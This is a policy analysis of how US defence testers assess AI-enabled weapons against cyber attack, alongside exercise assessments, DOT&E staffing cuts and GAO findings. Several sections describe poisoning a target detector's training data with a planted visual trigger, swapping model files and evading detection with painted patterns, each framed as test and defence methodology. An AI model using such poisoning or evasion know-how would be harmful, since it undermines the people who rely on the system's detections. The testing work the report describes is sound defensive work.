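Defenders who see a real drop in performance should still usually suspect an ordinary cause first. Suppose someone tampers with 2% of the monthly models, and 90% of those then do noticeably worse on one type of launcher. Suppose 10% of untouched models also do worse because of normal variation in retraining. Out of 1,000 models, 18 have a drop caused by tampering and 98 have one with an ordinary cause, so a drop means tampering only about 16% of the time. If unexplained logins are ten times as common in months with tampering, and are otherwise unrelated to the drop, then seeing both a login and a drop raises the probability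 of tampering to about 65%. The people who watch the network and those who watch the model's scores need to share what they find, because neither group could reach that figure alone.

To narrow down the cause of a single missed launcher, the defenders can first compare the hash of the model on the aircraft with that of the approved model, which exposes a replaced file within minutes. If the hashes match, they run the saved frames through a clean copy of the model and its software on another computer. If the results differ from the aircraft's, the likely cause is tampering with the aircraft's software or settings, or a hardware fault.

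If the clean copy also misses the launcher, the weakness is in the model or the scene. The defenders can then cover any unusual marking in the picture and run the picture again. If the flag appears, the marking probably caused the miss, although the defenders still won't know whether the enemy painted it for that purpose. They would need the training images to tell whether the pattern exploits a natural weakness or is a trigger that someone planted through poisoned data.

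Testers should therefore record three detection times: when someone noticed that the model was performing badly, when someone noticed an intrusion, and when someone connected the two. They should also ask the defenders after normal missions whether they think an attack occurred, because a team that blames an attacker for every launcher the model misses will detect every attack but will also keep grounding the aircraft when there has been none.

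DoD's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* has a table of security priorities for monitoring AI systems, but the guide supports the Risk Management Framework, the process behind an authority to operate. Following the guide would presumably give defenders better records to consult, and an adversarial assessment can test whether they use those records in time.

### Recovering when the last good model is unknown

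OPTEVFOR takes its definition of recovery from a 2022 guide to cyber survivability. The system should return to a "known good condition" or at least regain enough capability to complete the mission. For most software these are nearly the same, because a clean installation is both trustworthy and fully capable. Recovering from the replaced model file is also easy, because the approved file still exists and can be identified by its hash.

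If training data is poisoned, a model can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose the defenders discover in May that the model ignores launchers with a white square on the roof. They can test April's model, then March's, until they find one that flags the marked launchers. But if they know only that someone had access to the depot, and the access records begin in February, they cannot be sure that any model trained since then is clean, or even January's, which the records don't cover. The newest model is the best at finding ordinary launchers, but the easiest to trust is an old one from before the depot had any outside connection.

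Suppose that old model finds 84% of launchers, marked or not, while May's model finds 90% of unmarked launchers and none of the marked ones. The old model is the better choice if more than about 7% of the enemy's launchers carry the mark, because the overall detection rate of May's model then falls below 84%. The commander must choose without knowing that share. If the defenders do not know what the trigger looks like, nobody can count the marked launchers.

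After an intrusion, the crew could do better to keep the damaged model running and watch the whole picture than to switch the model off, which is a natural reaction. If the operator finds one launcher in three unaided, the unit would find 73% of launchers with the replaced model from the earlier calculation, which misses four in ten, but only 33% without it. The exception is if the attacker has also made the model produce so many false flags that the operator cannot keep up.

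A short recovery time is therefore misleading by itself. A crew that reinstalls April's model within an hour counts as having recovered quickly, even if that model is poisoned too. In a test on an isolated copy of the depot's system, the red team knows when it planted the images, so the testers can check whether the crew chose a clean model. They should record which model the crew chose, the crew's evidence for trusting it, and how many launchers the model finds.

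The 2022 guide has a fourth heading, "adapt", for a system's ability to keep changing as threats and vulnerabilities change. OPTEVFOR does not expect it to affect how its testers run a test. That is reasonable for a ship whose software changes once a year, but the aircraft adapts every month through retraining, which an enemy would try to poison. Retraining is also the lasting repair for a painted pattern, so a test that leaves out adaptation leaves out that repair.

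### Working out how much the missions prove

The three missions flown before the analyst noticed the login are too few to support a strong conclusion. The controllers could load the replaced file by white card for seven more missions, using a second crew that has not heard about the intrusion, and compare all ten with 20 normal missions from the effectiveness test. Suppose 18 of the 20 normal missions succeed and 5 of the 10 attacked missions do. Those rates, 90% and 50%, would be close to the 87% and 54% that the earlier calculation predicts for a unit that must report both launchers.

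Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, calculates how likely chance alone is to produce such a split. Seven of the 30 missions failed. If the attack made no difference, those failures could have fallen among the 30 missions in any of 2,035,800 ways. In 52,200 of these, at least five failures fall among the ten attacked missions. The ratio, known as the *p*-value, is about 0.026.

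A *p*-value of 0.026 means that a split this uneven would be rare if the attack were harmless. It does not mean that the attack has a 2.6% chance of being harmless, and it does not measure the size of the harm. The best estimate is that the attack lowers the success rate by 40 percentage points, but a common method for calculating a 95% confidence interval gives a range of about 7 to 67 points. A commander could reasonably accept that the attack is a real threat and still not know whether its effect is small or large.

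The result is also fragile. If one more attacked mission had succeeded, making it 6 of 10, the two-sided *p*-value would have been about 0.14, which most analysts would not find convincing. A test this small can also easily miss a harmful attack. If the true success rates are 87% without the attack and 54% with it, a test with 20 normal and 10 attacked missions gives a *p*-value below 0.05 slightly less than half the time. A finding of "no statistically significant effect" from such a test would therefore be very weak evidence that the attack was harmless.

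Fisher's test also assumes that the missions differed only by chance and by the attack. If all the normal missions come first, the attacked ones might go worse because the weather has worsened, or better because the operators have practiced. One compromise is to fly most of the normal missions first, to protect the baseline, and a few at the end, which would also check that the restoration worked.

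### Why ten failures may count as one

When a red team fails, the result is more reassuring the more attempts it made. Suppose the team tries ten times to replace the model file and fails each time. If each attempt independently had a probability *q* of success, the chance of ten failures would be (1 − *q*)¹⁰, which equals 5% when *q* ≈ 0.26. The result is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, at the one-sided 95% level. Lowering that limit to 10% would take 29 failures in a row, and lowering it to 5% would take 59.

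Wells and Hoover list repeatability among their measures for every kind of cyber effect, but repeating an attack does not make the attempts independent. The same people make all ten attempts with the same tools, and if they have misunderstood how the loader checks its files, they will probably fail ten times for the same reason. If the ten attempts are variations on two ideas, they count as two independent attempts, and the upper limit is 78%. If they are all variations on one idea, the limit is 95%, which is almost uninformative.

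The attempts affect each other too. An analyst who catches the first one will watch the loader more closely, which makes later attempts harder than a real attacker's first try. The red team also learns from each failure, which makes later attempts easier. These effects can partly cancel, but it isn't safe to assume they do.

Attacks on a model are an extreme case because a model usually gives the same output every time it receives the same image, so running one altered image ten times counts as a single attempt. Ten flights over one painted launcher provide more evidence, because the light and the angle change, but they still test only one pattern. Similarly, the ten attacked missions above all used the same replacement file, so they are evidence only about that file. A more skilful attacker might build one that hides more launchers.

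A better record would group the attempts by method and describe what changed from one to the next. Reporting that the team made ten attempts using two methods, all without success, is less impressive than reporting only that ten attempts failed, but it gives the reader a fair basis for judging what the team might have missed.

### The Navy's scoring board

After a test, OPTEVFOR's scoring board verifies that the testers collected all the required data and identifies departures from the plan and limitations. The red team's lead runs the board. It does not decide how serious a weakness is or how it affects the mission.

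A form that lacks the right fields can therefore pass the board's review. If the plan asked only for network data, the board can find the data complete even though nobody recorded which model the aircraft carried. A flight with the wrong model version should count as a departure from the plan, but the board can notice it only if someone recorded the version. The proposed fields therefore have to be in the plan well before the test.

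The board's decisions can also change the statistics. Suppose the video link failed during one of the unsuccessful attacked missions, for reasons unrelated to the red team. Excluding that mission leaves 5 successes in 9 and raises the *p*-value to about 0.06. Excluding it may be justified, but the plan should contain the rule for exclusions, because people who already know the result will find it hard to judge them fairly.

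The red team's lead runs the board that checks the red team's data, which is a little uncomfortable, but the lead knows best what happened and others review the work afterwards. The director of OPTEVFOR's cyber division, or the deputy, checks the draft findings for technical accuracy. The findings then go to a working group, where the division responsible for that type of system adds the severity of each deficiency and its "mission relation", the test director's explanation of how the weakness affects the mission. Two more boards of senior officials review the result before the report is final.

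The test director, who knows the mission but may know little about machine learning, therefore adds the link between exploit and mission to the Navy's findings fairly late. For the replaced file, the director should have the whole chain, including the model's loss of performance, the operator's catch rate and the mission results. With only the red team's account, the director might write that the attacker "altered target detection", which could mean anything from one missed launcher to a useless aircraft.

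The severity factors in the 2022 edition of OPTEVFOR's handbook included the access and skill an attack needs, whether there were signs of the attack while it was happening, and whether the system could then recover. The 2025 list omits detection and recovery, though it allows for other factors. Test directors should probably keep considering both for AI-enabled weapons, since an attack that hides launchers unnoticed for a month may be worse than one that blacks out the screen for an hour.

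The final rating can stay in place after the tested model has been replaced. OPTEVFOR can check that a program has corrected a deficiency, but that check alone does not change a system's rating from "Not Cyber Survivable" to "Cyber Survivable". Reversing an unsatisfactory result normally takes a formal follow-on test. If the May assessment goes badly and the depot fixes the model in June, the aircraft may still carry the May rating after many more monthly model updates.

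## Assessing fielded systems during combatant command exercises

A cyber rating from May is weak evidence of how well the hypothetical aircraft would withstand a cyberattack in October, when it carries a newer model and exchanges data with systems that the May test didn't include. Through its Cyber Assessment Program, DOT&E also assesses systems already in service, mostly during exercises in which a combatant command's staff rehearse a war.

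An exercise lets testers assess whether a whole command can do its mission with many connected systems, whereas an acquisition test assesses a unit equipped with one program's product. Suppose a command plans to find and strike mobile launchers with the help of an aircraft. It also needs a fuel database, an airfield schedule, a network to carry reports and a headquarters to choose targets. An attacker who cannot breach the aircraft's own systems might still ground it by cancelling its fuel delivery. Testers in the aircraft's acquisition test would probably have assumed that the fuel would arrive.

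Connected systems can also share a weakness that separate tests would miss. Suppose the aircraft's reports can reach headquarters by two routes, and an attacker has a 10% chance of cutting each one. If the two attacks are independent, the chance of losing both routes is 1%. If both routes depend on the same login service, one stolen administrator account could cut both, and the chance of losing both may be close to 10%. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) warned that links between systems magnify local vulnerabilities, and that cloud services have let users concentrate the risks of several missions on shared infrastructure.

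### The blue, green and red teams

Congress started the program in the appropriations bill for fiscal year 2003. The bill directed the commands and services to conduct realistic evaluations of their information security, and of whether their systems could exchange data, during major exercises. The operational test agencies, the services' information warfare centres and the National Security Agency had to help, while DOT&E oversaw the work and reported on it each year. The Department planned to spend $156 million on the program through fiscal year 2009, according to DOT&E's fiscal year 2004 report, *Information Assurance (IA) and Interoperability Evaluations During Combatant Command and Service Exercises*.

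In a full assessment, a blue team looked for vulnerabilities openly, a green team helped the command fix them, and a red team attacked. If the command had approved a full attack, the red team started work about nine months before the exercise. The blue team came about six months before, which left time for repairs. During the exercise, the red team attacked while testers recorded how well the staff protected their networks, detected intrusions, reacted and restored services. The command then received the results, and the cycle started again, sometimes with harder attacks.

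Six exercises in fiscal year 2004 had red, blue and green teams, and another 12 had only blue and green teams. Every blue and red team found vulnerabilities. Most were basic, such as open ports or missing intrusion detectors, and a trained administrator could easily fix them. Some came back when administrators reloaded old software from backup disks.

DOT&E also found that commands that accepted all three teams could defend against more capable attackers than those that accepted only two. The prospect of an attack may have made commands prepare, or well-prepared commands may have been more willing to face a red team, since commands could choose how much assessment to accept. DOT&E noted the correlation between willingness and preparation but could not separate the two explanations with one year's data.

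In fiscal year 2018, DOT&E published a handbook for the assessment teams and reported rising demand from the commands. By fiscal year 2020, according to DOT&E, the teams had included cyber attacks in 16 exercises that certified major Army and Marine Corps forces for deployment during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They had also held 65 events to fix vulnerabilities.

### Fighting through an attack

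By fiscal year 2019 the Department was paying more attention to whether commands could complete their missions under attack, as well as whether they could keep attackers out. DOT&E's *FY19 Cybersecurity* justifies this by pointing out that attackers can turn most new vulnerabilities into weapons within 30 days, before the Department can patch them all. Every command should therefore assume that attackers will get in, and should practise working without some of its systems.

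In that year's assessments, red teams used stolen passwords to move across networks and take information at will. They also helped the exercise's opposing force, the people who play the enemy, use the stolen information. The opposing force could, for example, use a stolen flight schedule to learn when an airfield would be full of aircraft. By fiscal year 2023, specialists were translating cyber effects into mission effects for the exercise controllers, who added them to the scenario, according to DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)*.

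DOT&E saw very few commands recover from an attack in fiscal year 2019, partly because detection and recovery either never happened or took longer than the exercise. Most exercises also did not let red teams cause major damage, so the staff had nothing serious to recover from. The shortage of recoveries therefore only partly reflects the commands' ability to recover. DOT&E had been complaining about such limits on red teams for more than a decade.

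In fiscal year 2023, relatively simple cyber attacks delivered by radio caused critical mission disruptions. DefenseScoop quoted Pentagon spokesperson Jeff Jurgensen as saying that such attacks become more attractive to an adversary as ground networks improve. DOT&E had collected two years of data on how attacks could affect the transponders that identify friendly aircraft, and developed tools to reproduce the effects safely on aircraft flying in exercises. Crews can then respond to the failure itself instead of reading about it on a white card.

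The office also designed a wargame to simulate losses that commands would not normally permit in an exercise. In fiscal year 2025, it ran the game with the Department's cyber defence command, which used the results to revise how it makes decisions. A wargame can reveal a confused chain of command cheaply, but it doesn't test whether participants can restore a real server.

### Operations lasting months

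In fiscal year 2019, DOT&E supported six persistent cyberspace operations, its term for long-running red-team operations outside exercises. Fixes to the critical vulnerabilities found during these operations reduced the risk to missions.

The best-documented example lasted about six months in fiscal year 2023. Three red teams, working in several regions with targets based on real intelligence, supported Indo-Pacific Command's Pacific Sentry exercise and Transportation Command's Turbo Challenge exercise. In operations like this, the teams pass the access they gain to the red teams in the exercise.

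This gives better evidence than a white card because the attackers actually gained their access. Readers of the results still need to know how long the attackers took to get in, because otherwise a command that kept them out for five months could look the same as one that let them in on the first day.

In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E reported six such campaigns. Red teams used access gained at one command to prepare attacks in another's region, as a foreign intelligence service might. This also let scarce teams support several exercises at once. Separate teams carried out nine physical assessments of secure facilities, where an intruder may be able to give a remote attacker access.

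### Findings from 2004 to 2025

The table summarises DOT&E's published findings for five fiscal years. The 2020 findings are as reported by Smith, a MeriTalk journalist. Only the last row describes the present state. The totals for 2023 and 2025 are sums of the events in DOT&E's tables.

| Fiscal year | Assessments | What the attackers achieved | How defenders and commands coped |
|---|---|---|---|
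| 2004 | 18 exercises with at least blue and green teams | Every blue and red team found vulnerabilities | Immature procedures for detecting, reacting and restoring, but a good response to problems once found |
| 2019 | 38 events and 6 persistent operations | Free movement across networks with stolen passwords | Few rapid detections or effective responses, and very few recoveries |
| 2020 | 50 | More difficulty getting into some systems | Improvements that did not outpace adversaries |
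| 2023 | 50 | General success once inside the perimeter | Better perimeters and faster detection at several commands, but often weak defences against an intruder already inside |
| 2025 | 72, including 6 persistent operations | More difficulty gaining and keeping access | More incident reports from Navy ships, but gaps in reporting and in sharing intelligence |

Defences also improved in the years in between, but serious gaps remained. For fiscal year 2017, Defense Daily's *DOT&E Report* reported that some network defences had improved but flaws in software patching persisted. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program* reports 45 assessments in fiscal year 2021. A year later, DOT&E found that commands could fight through attacks better if they had well-trained defenders and adopted even part of "Zero Trust", a design that assumes intruders are already on the network.

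The totals overstate the growth in exercise assessments. Excluding persistent operations, the number of events rose from 38 in 2019 to 50 in 2023 and 66 in 2025. But the number of events in which testers assessed mission effects, the work closest to the program's original purpose, rose only from 12 to 15 and then 16. Most of the recent growth was in other work, such as physical assessments, cooperative events and assessments of the US military's own offensive capabilities.

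It is also hard to tell whether red teams now find it more difficult to get in because defences have improved or because the teams have become weaker. The Department has bought many new sensors and tools, but in 2019 DOT&E wrote that the skills of several certified teams had declined so far that it could no longer use them effectively. Its latest report cites the difficulty as a reason to give red teams more resources, which suggests that DOT&E does not attribute the difficulty to better defences alone.

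The Navy's result also needs careful interpretation, because the crews had reason to be alert. Ships reported more incidents when red teams attacked them, and DOT&E attributed this to a team of cyber defenders on board and to planned responses that the defenders distributed before each assessment. Reporting did improve, but an attack in an ordinary month, without newly distributed instructions, would be a harder test.

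### The program after the staff cuts

The program survived the reduction of DOT&E that Hegseth ordered in May 2025. It has its own chapter under "DOT&E-managed activities" in the report for fiscal year 2025. The chapter covers plans for 2026 and at least some work at every combatant command, but it does not discuss the cuts.

Those 72 events are weaker evidence of the program's current condition than they seem, because the fiscal year began in October 2024, almost eight months before the order. The figures for fiscal year 2026 will be better evidence. The order may also affect the program less than other parts of the office, because the program pays red teams, test agencies and research centres to do much of the work.

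The assessments still influenced decisions in 2025. The commander of the 16th Air Force asked DOT&E to assess the risks before the Air Force extended a contracted computer service from a few bases to the whole department, and approved the expansion after seeing the results. DOT&E also wrote six reports on the Joint Fires Network, a system for coordinating strikes across the services, and its developers used them to fix problems early.

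Exercise data may also help where acquisition testing has fallen short. In 2025, DOT&E had too little data to judge whether US Cyber Command's main collection of cyber warfare systems could withstand an attack. It was working with the command on how the exercise program could support assessments of the infrastructure behind the command's cyber operations.

### What an exercise could reveal about AI tools

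Assessors could use exercises to answer some questions about AI tools that acquisition tests leave open. The suggestions here are inferences from how exercises work, not DOT&E procedures.

A yearly exercise would give testers a regular chance to check for drift, the loss of accuracy as conditions become less like those in a model's training data. The aircraft's model may identify launchers well in May but worse in October, when the trees are bare and the enemy has new camouflage nets. Monthly retraining should help, but only if the depot's new images include those changes.

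Exercises can reveal a decline in the aircraft's performance only if it flies and its camera records real objects. If the enemy exists only in a simulation, the launchers will look the way programmers drew them, perhaps years ago. The aircraft's score in such an exercise could stay the same while its performance on real launchers falls.

Live data feeds are a better reason to use exercises. Suppose headquarters has an AI tool that combines the aircraft's flags with radar tracks and reports from other units, then recommends targets. In an acquisition test, the program may supply clean copies of those feeds. In an exercise, other organisations supply them, and some reports will arrive late, twice or in the wrong format. An attacker could also corrupt a feed without accessing the tool, and the program's staff might have no authority to test that feed.

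Exercises are probably most useful for measuring how much people rely on a tool. A staff officer who has used it for nine days and has a general waiting for an answer may check its recommendations less carefully than a volunteer in a two-hour test. The controllers know where the simulated enemy is, so they can count the wrong recommendations the staff accept.

Suppose testers plant ten false targets in the first week and ten in the second, and the staff reject eight in the first week but only four in the second. The staff could have become tired or started to trust the tool too much. But chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in six. Testers would want to repeat the trial, but a command is unlikely to rerun a major exercise for that purpose. They could combine results from several exercises, though the tool and the staff would have changed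 in between.

### Published assessments of decision aids

DOT&E's reports for fiscal years 2019, 2023 and 2025 contain no results for an AI decision aid under cyber attack in an exercise. The closest case is Project IKE, a prototype that DOT&E observed in several command exercises in 2019 but did not describe as AI. It gave commanders of US cyber forces information about threats and their own teams, and helped them develop courses of action.

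The observations would still apply to an AI tool. Project IKE could give commanders a useful picture if it received timely data in the right format, but the demonstrations depended on people entering large amounts of data by hand. DOT&E also warned that an adversary who inserted false reports could keep an intrusion from appearing on commanders' displays. A test of the software alone, with a prepared database, could have missed both problems.

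For fiscal year 2025, DOT&E listed one assessment of AI and machine learning among 17 special events but did not name the system or give a result. A separate DOT&E program was developing procedures for staff at two North American defence headquarters who use language models to summarise documents. Its team watched staff try a prototype procedure and held a field test. The aim was to save time without losing accuracy, and DOT&E did not mention any attack on the models.

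### When training comes first

Commands hold exercises to train their staff, so testers have to work around the training. In 2025 the commands were still cautious about simulated attacks that might interfere with it, although they allowed controlled, low-impact ones. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for fiscal year 2024 reports that some of that year's operational and live fire tests lacked data on mission effects because they took place during training exercises or daily operations, where the test's objectives had lower priority.

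Ending a cyber effect early to protect training loses more information when the effect is a misleading AI tool than when it is a dead screen. Exercise controllers can restore a dead screen after an hour and still learn something about how the staff responded. False targets might mislead the staff for two days, but a controller who sees the training going wrong will probably step in long before that. If the controller steps in after three hours, the testers know only that the staff had not noticed the problem by then. They should record it that way, because counting it as a detection at three hours would make the average detection time too short.

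Outsiders will rarely see the results of these assessments. In fiscal year 2023, the program prepared a classified report on each command and service assessment. DOT&E's public list of its fiscal year 2024 reports includes a cyber assessment of US European Command, but gives only the title and date. The lack of published results on attacks against AI tools is therefore only weak evidence that teams have not attacked them in exercises.

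Some commands have become more willing to accept realistic attacks. In 2023, DOT&E described several whose leaders wanted "mission rehearsals" instead of training exercises, with Indo-Pacific Command furthest along. Testers assessing an AI tool could start there and ask to attack the tool on the last day of an exercise, when the staff have met most of their training goals and a serious failure would disrupt less training. The staff would be tired by then and might expect something unusual, so the testers should ask them afterwards whether they guessed the tool was under attack.

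## What DOT&E has reported about testing models and their data

Most results of cyber assessments are secret, so outsiders rely on DOT&E's annual report to Congress to learn what testers still can't do. Each report has a chapter on test resources that lists shortages of ranges, equipment and people. The fiscal year 2025 chapter mentions AI three times but doesn't list the testing of machine-learning models, or of the data that feed them, as a gap in cyber testing. The closest it comes is a request for cyber testers who understand AI-based attack and defence.

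The omission doesn't show that DOT&E thinks models are easy to test. The chapter covers "general areas of concern", so it could leave out a narrower shortage. The office's manual also requires testers to attack models, which suggests that it sees some risk there. But Congress and the services use the chapter to decide what to pay for, so it is harder to get money to fix a shortage that DOT&E leaves out.

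### The gaps that DOT&E states

The report for fiscal year 2024 was blunter about AI in general. According to Bertuca's (2025) summary in *Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare*, testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies such as AI and hypersonics. The word "against" suggests that AI here is at least as much something a weapon has to face as something inside it. That year, DOT&E also listed AI among the skills its workforce needed.

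DOT&E expected its new manuals to help. During fiscal year 2024 it finished addressing comments on the manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems, which it published in December 2024. Even if a manual tells a test agency to poison a copy of the training data, the agency still needs people who know how to do it. According to Bertuca, DOT&E acknowledged in the report that testers would also need more resources.

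DOT&E's goals for the same year, set out in its *Strategy Implementation Plan*, cover AI and cyber defence separately. The goal of improving survivability includes reducing critical vulnerabilities. AI comes under a goal on weapons that change over time, which is intended to produce an adequate assessment of "operational and ethical performance". A poisoned model belongs under both goals, so the staff working on either could reasonably expect the others to deal with it.

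The table lists requests in the fiscal year 2025 report that could help testers attack a model. The last comes from the introduction and the others from the chapter on resources. The right-hand column is inference.

| Request | Purpose that DOT&E gives | Possible use in attacking a model |
|---|---|---|
| People skilled in software integration and data analysis | Measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems | Counting the launchers that a model misses under attack |
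| Cyber testers who know AI-based attack and defence | Defending against nation states | Little, unless they also know how to fool a model |
| A simulated range that accepts real hardware and software | Faster assessment of autonomous systems | Running a replaced model file on the aircraft's own computer |
| Cyber effects in accredited simulations | Assessing survivability | Letting a crew work with a misled model |
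| Realistic target networks and opposing forces | Testing the cyber tools that US forces use themselves | Building a copy of a depot in which testers can poison data safely |
| Diagnostics built into software | Finding operational problems early | Recording the model's version and confidence scores |

A test agency could assemble much of what it needs for the hypothetical aircraft from this list, if someone requested the items for that purpose. A range manager who has money for realistic enemy networks will build them, and has no reason to build a copy of an American depot that retrains image detectors.

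### The gaps that its own rules imply

Comparing the AI manual's requirements with the requests in the resources chapter suggests a second set of gaps. These are inferences, and DOT&E has not listed them as shortages.

The independent test set consists of images that testers withhold from the developer. Someone has to photograph launchers of every important type, label the pictures, store them securely and keep adding new ones. In the chapter, DOT&E asks for better data infrastructure, but mainly so that testers can collect and process test results faster. Poisoning tests also need an isolated copy of the training system and computers for retraining the model, and DOT&E requests neither in the chapter. Evasion tests are a little better supported, because DOT&E's list includes movable replicas of enemy vehicles that testers could paint.

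The amount of work depends heavily on how much of it testers can automate. Suppose 20 weapons contain detectors that developers retrain every month, which makes 240 new models a year. If checking each model takes a tester one day, one person could do almost all of the work. If each model also needs a two-week search for new camouflage patterns, the total is 2,640 working days, or about a year's work for 12 people. Twelve people is not many for the Defense Department, but they would have to know how to break image detectors, and DOT&E does not say in its published account how many such specialists the test agencies have.

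### What a program entry can prove

Most of the annual report consists of entries on individual weapons, which are difficult to use as evidence of whether anyone has attacked a model. The list of contents for fiscal year 2025 includes the Navy's MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed aircraft that flies from carriers, and an Army program for small drones launched from other aircraft. Neither title shows whether the weapon contains a trained model. Readers also can't infer this from whether a weapon has a crew, because an aircraft can fly itself using only rules that programmers wrote, and a fully crewed weapon may use a trained detector to find targets.

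Suppose an entry on the invented aircraft reported that testers had completed cooperative and adversarial assessments and that the aircraft was survivable. A reader would know that a red team had attacked something during a mission, but not whether it had attacked the loader or only something else, such as the ground station. To count as evidence about the model, the entry would need to mention a specific attack, such as a replaced file or altered training images. Ideally, it would also give the number of launchers that the aircraft then missed.

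Testers might have tried such an attack even if the entry didn't mention one. They may have described it in a classified report or done it in an earlier fiscal year. Even fairly detailed entries omit a lot, as the F-35 entry did about the aircraft's missing cyber tests. Because DOT&E chooses what to publish, a count of entries that mention attacks on models would set only a lower limit on what testers had done.

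### What others have found

In work for DOT&E, the Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2025) built a prototype framework for testing AI and tried it on a model that interprets radio signals and one that handles language. Its conclusions were more specific than those in DOT&E's annual reports. It recommended a reliable "test harness" (software that runs a model through a set of tests and records the results) and agreed policies, standards and metrics. It also called for future work to distinguish more clearly between testing a model and testing the system that contains it. This distinction matters for the aircraft because its operator can make up for some of the model's mistakes.

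The center chose a language model for this research, although the AI manual, published the month before, excludes generative AI until test procedures mature. The research could help those procedures mature, but the center described its prototype as a foundation for further work, so a test agency could not adopt it unchanged.

*Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from the office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

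The broadest outside review is *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by GAO, the congressional auditor. It examines "Responsible AI", the Department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The Department reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026. GAO looked at a selection that included automatic target recognition, which is close to what the invented aircraft does.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story published by KJZZ, gives some of the answers from GAO's survey of officials from ten AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the Department's Responsible AI principles. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the project after deployment.

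The six projects that found risks are probably less worrying than they sound, because their teams at least looked for them. The other four may be safer or may just have had less scrutiny. GAO's director for the review noted that some projects were at an early stage. The three who did not know about monitoring are a bigger concern for cyber testers. If nobody monitors a fielded model's performance, nobody will notice when poisoned data degrades it, and the crew will have no reason to go back to an earlier version. The principles come from a memo and are not binding, but the AI manual separately requires testers to support monitoring.

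These answers don't show whether anyone attacked the ten models. They also don't support an estimate that about 113 of the 378 uses have uncertain monitoring, because the sample is very small and GAO drew it from selected parts of the Department.

The office responsible for these principles is also understaffed. It belongs to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, who is separate from DOT&E and has reported to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering since August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reported that three of the office's ten authorised posts were filled in February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Department's Responsible AI plan were still incomplete that April. A council for comparing problems across the Department did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Department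 accepted GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but had not carried them out by 22 October, according to KJZZ.

### The 2025 staff cuts

DOT&E lost many of its own staff over the same period. When Hegseth ordered the reduction in May 2025, he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. Defense News reported in *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military members before the order, and that the Department estimated the savings at more than $300 million a year. That is about $5 million for each civilian post the office lost, so most of the savings would have to come from something other than salaries, presumably contracts.

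GAO published the number of authorised civilian posts in its report of 30 June 2026. The totals are sums of its figures.

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber Assessment Program | 10 | 5 | 9 |
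| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office therefore lost 59 posts within a month and had regained 15 by January. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) refers to a cut of nearly 100 civilian posts, which is more than the office had.

The Cyber Assessment Program recovered best and was only one post short by January. That is good for the exercise assessments, although new hires may take years to learn what their predecessors knew. The table has no separate row for AI, and GAO's figures don't show whether DOT&E still has the chief learning and artificial intelligence officer post it had in 2024.

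DOT&E's action officers, who each follow particular programs, told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this raised the risk of weapons reaching the forces with undocumented operational shortfalls. Action officers have an obvious interest in saying that the office needs more people, but the risk they describe is plausible for AI-enabled weapons in particular. An expert on armoured vehicles who inherits a drone program can still ask whether the crew completed its mission, but may not know to ask whether the model the testers examined was the one the aircraft carried.

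Oversight became harder when work stopped on a support contract, which interrupted access to test data for about two months. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research contractor, manages the repository that holds the data, and GAO asked whether the Department should have its own. The loss of secure workspace also made oversight harder, because DOT&E staff need it to read classified test plans.

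In August 2026 the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) released a letter to Hegseth in which members of Congress complained that the Department had provided no analysis to justify the reorganisation. In June 2026, a year after most of the posts had been cut, DOT&E was analysing its workload in response to questions from Congress, according to GAO.

### How many programs DOT&E oversees

The office also shortened its oversight list, but published counts differ. GAO reports 265 programs for fiscal year 2024 and 173 for 2025. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, reports a drop from 251 to 152 after the staff cuts.

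GAO and POGO most likely counted different versions of the list. DOT&E issues revised lists at irregular intervals, while GAO reports one figure for each fiscal year. Classified programs could also explain some of the difference, if GAO counted them and POGO worked from public lists. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because a fixed group of them would have produced the same gap both times, but the gap grew from 14 programs before the cuts to 21 after. Both sources show a similar drop, 35% in GAO's figures and 39% in POGO's.

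Shortening the list did not fully offset the loss of staff. In May 2025 the four warfare areas had 62 civilian posts, or about 4.3 programs per post based on the 265 programs of fiscal year 2024. In June 2025, when staffing was lowest, there were about ten programs per post. By January 2026 the areas had 28 posts, or about 6.2 programs per post based on the 173 programs on the 2025 list. These ratios are rough because some posts are administrative and GAO's figures leave out military staff.

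Even with a full staff, DOT&E could miss programs on faster procurement routes. The "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services develop and field weapons quickly by skipping some usual steps. DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to expand its oversight of these programs, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Action officers still told GAO they were concerned that the services could use this route to avoid some operational and live fire testing. The concern applies strongly to AI, because a service that wants to field a new detector quickly has a strong reason to choose the fastest route. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether DOT&E needs an explicit duty to oversee such programs.

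### The missing links to the annual reports

On 30 July 2026, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its website. A stored copy of the site from December 2025 shows that the menu had gone back to the report for 2000. The Department described the removal as a proactive measure to strengthen "operational security".

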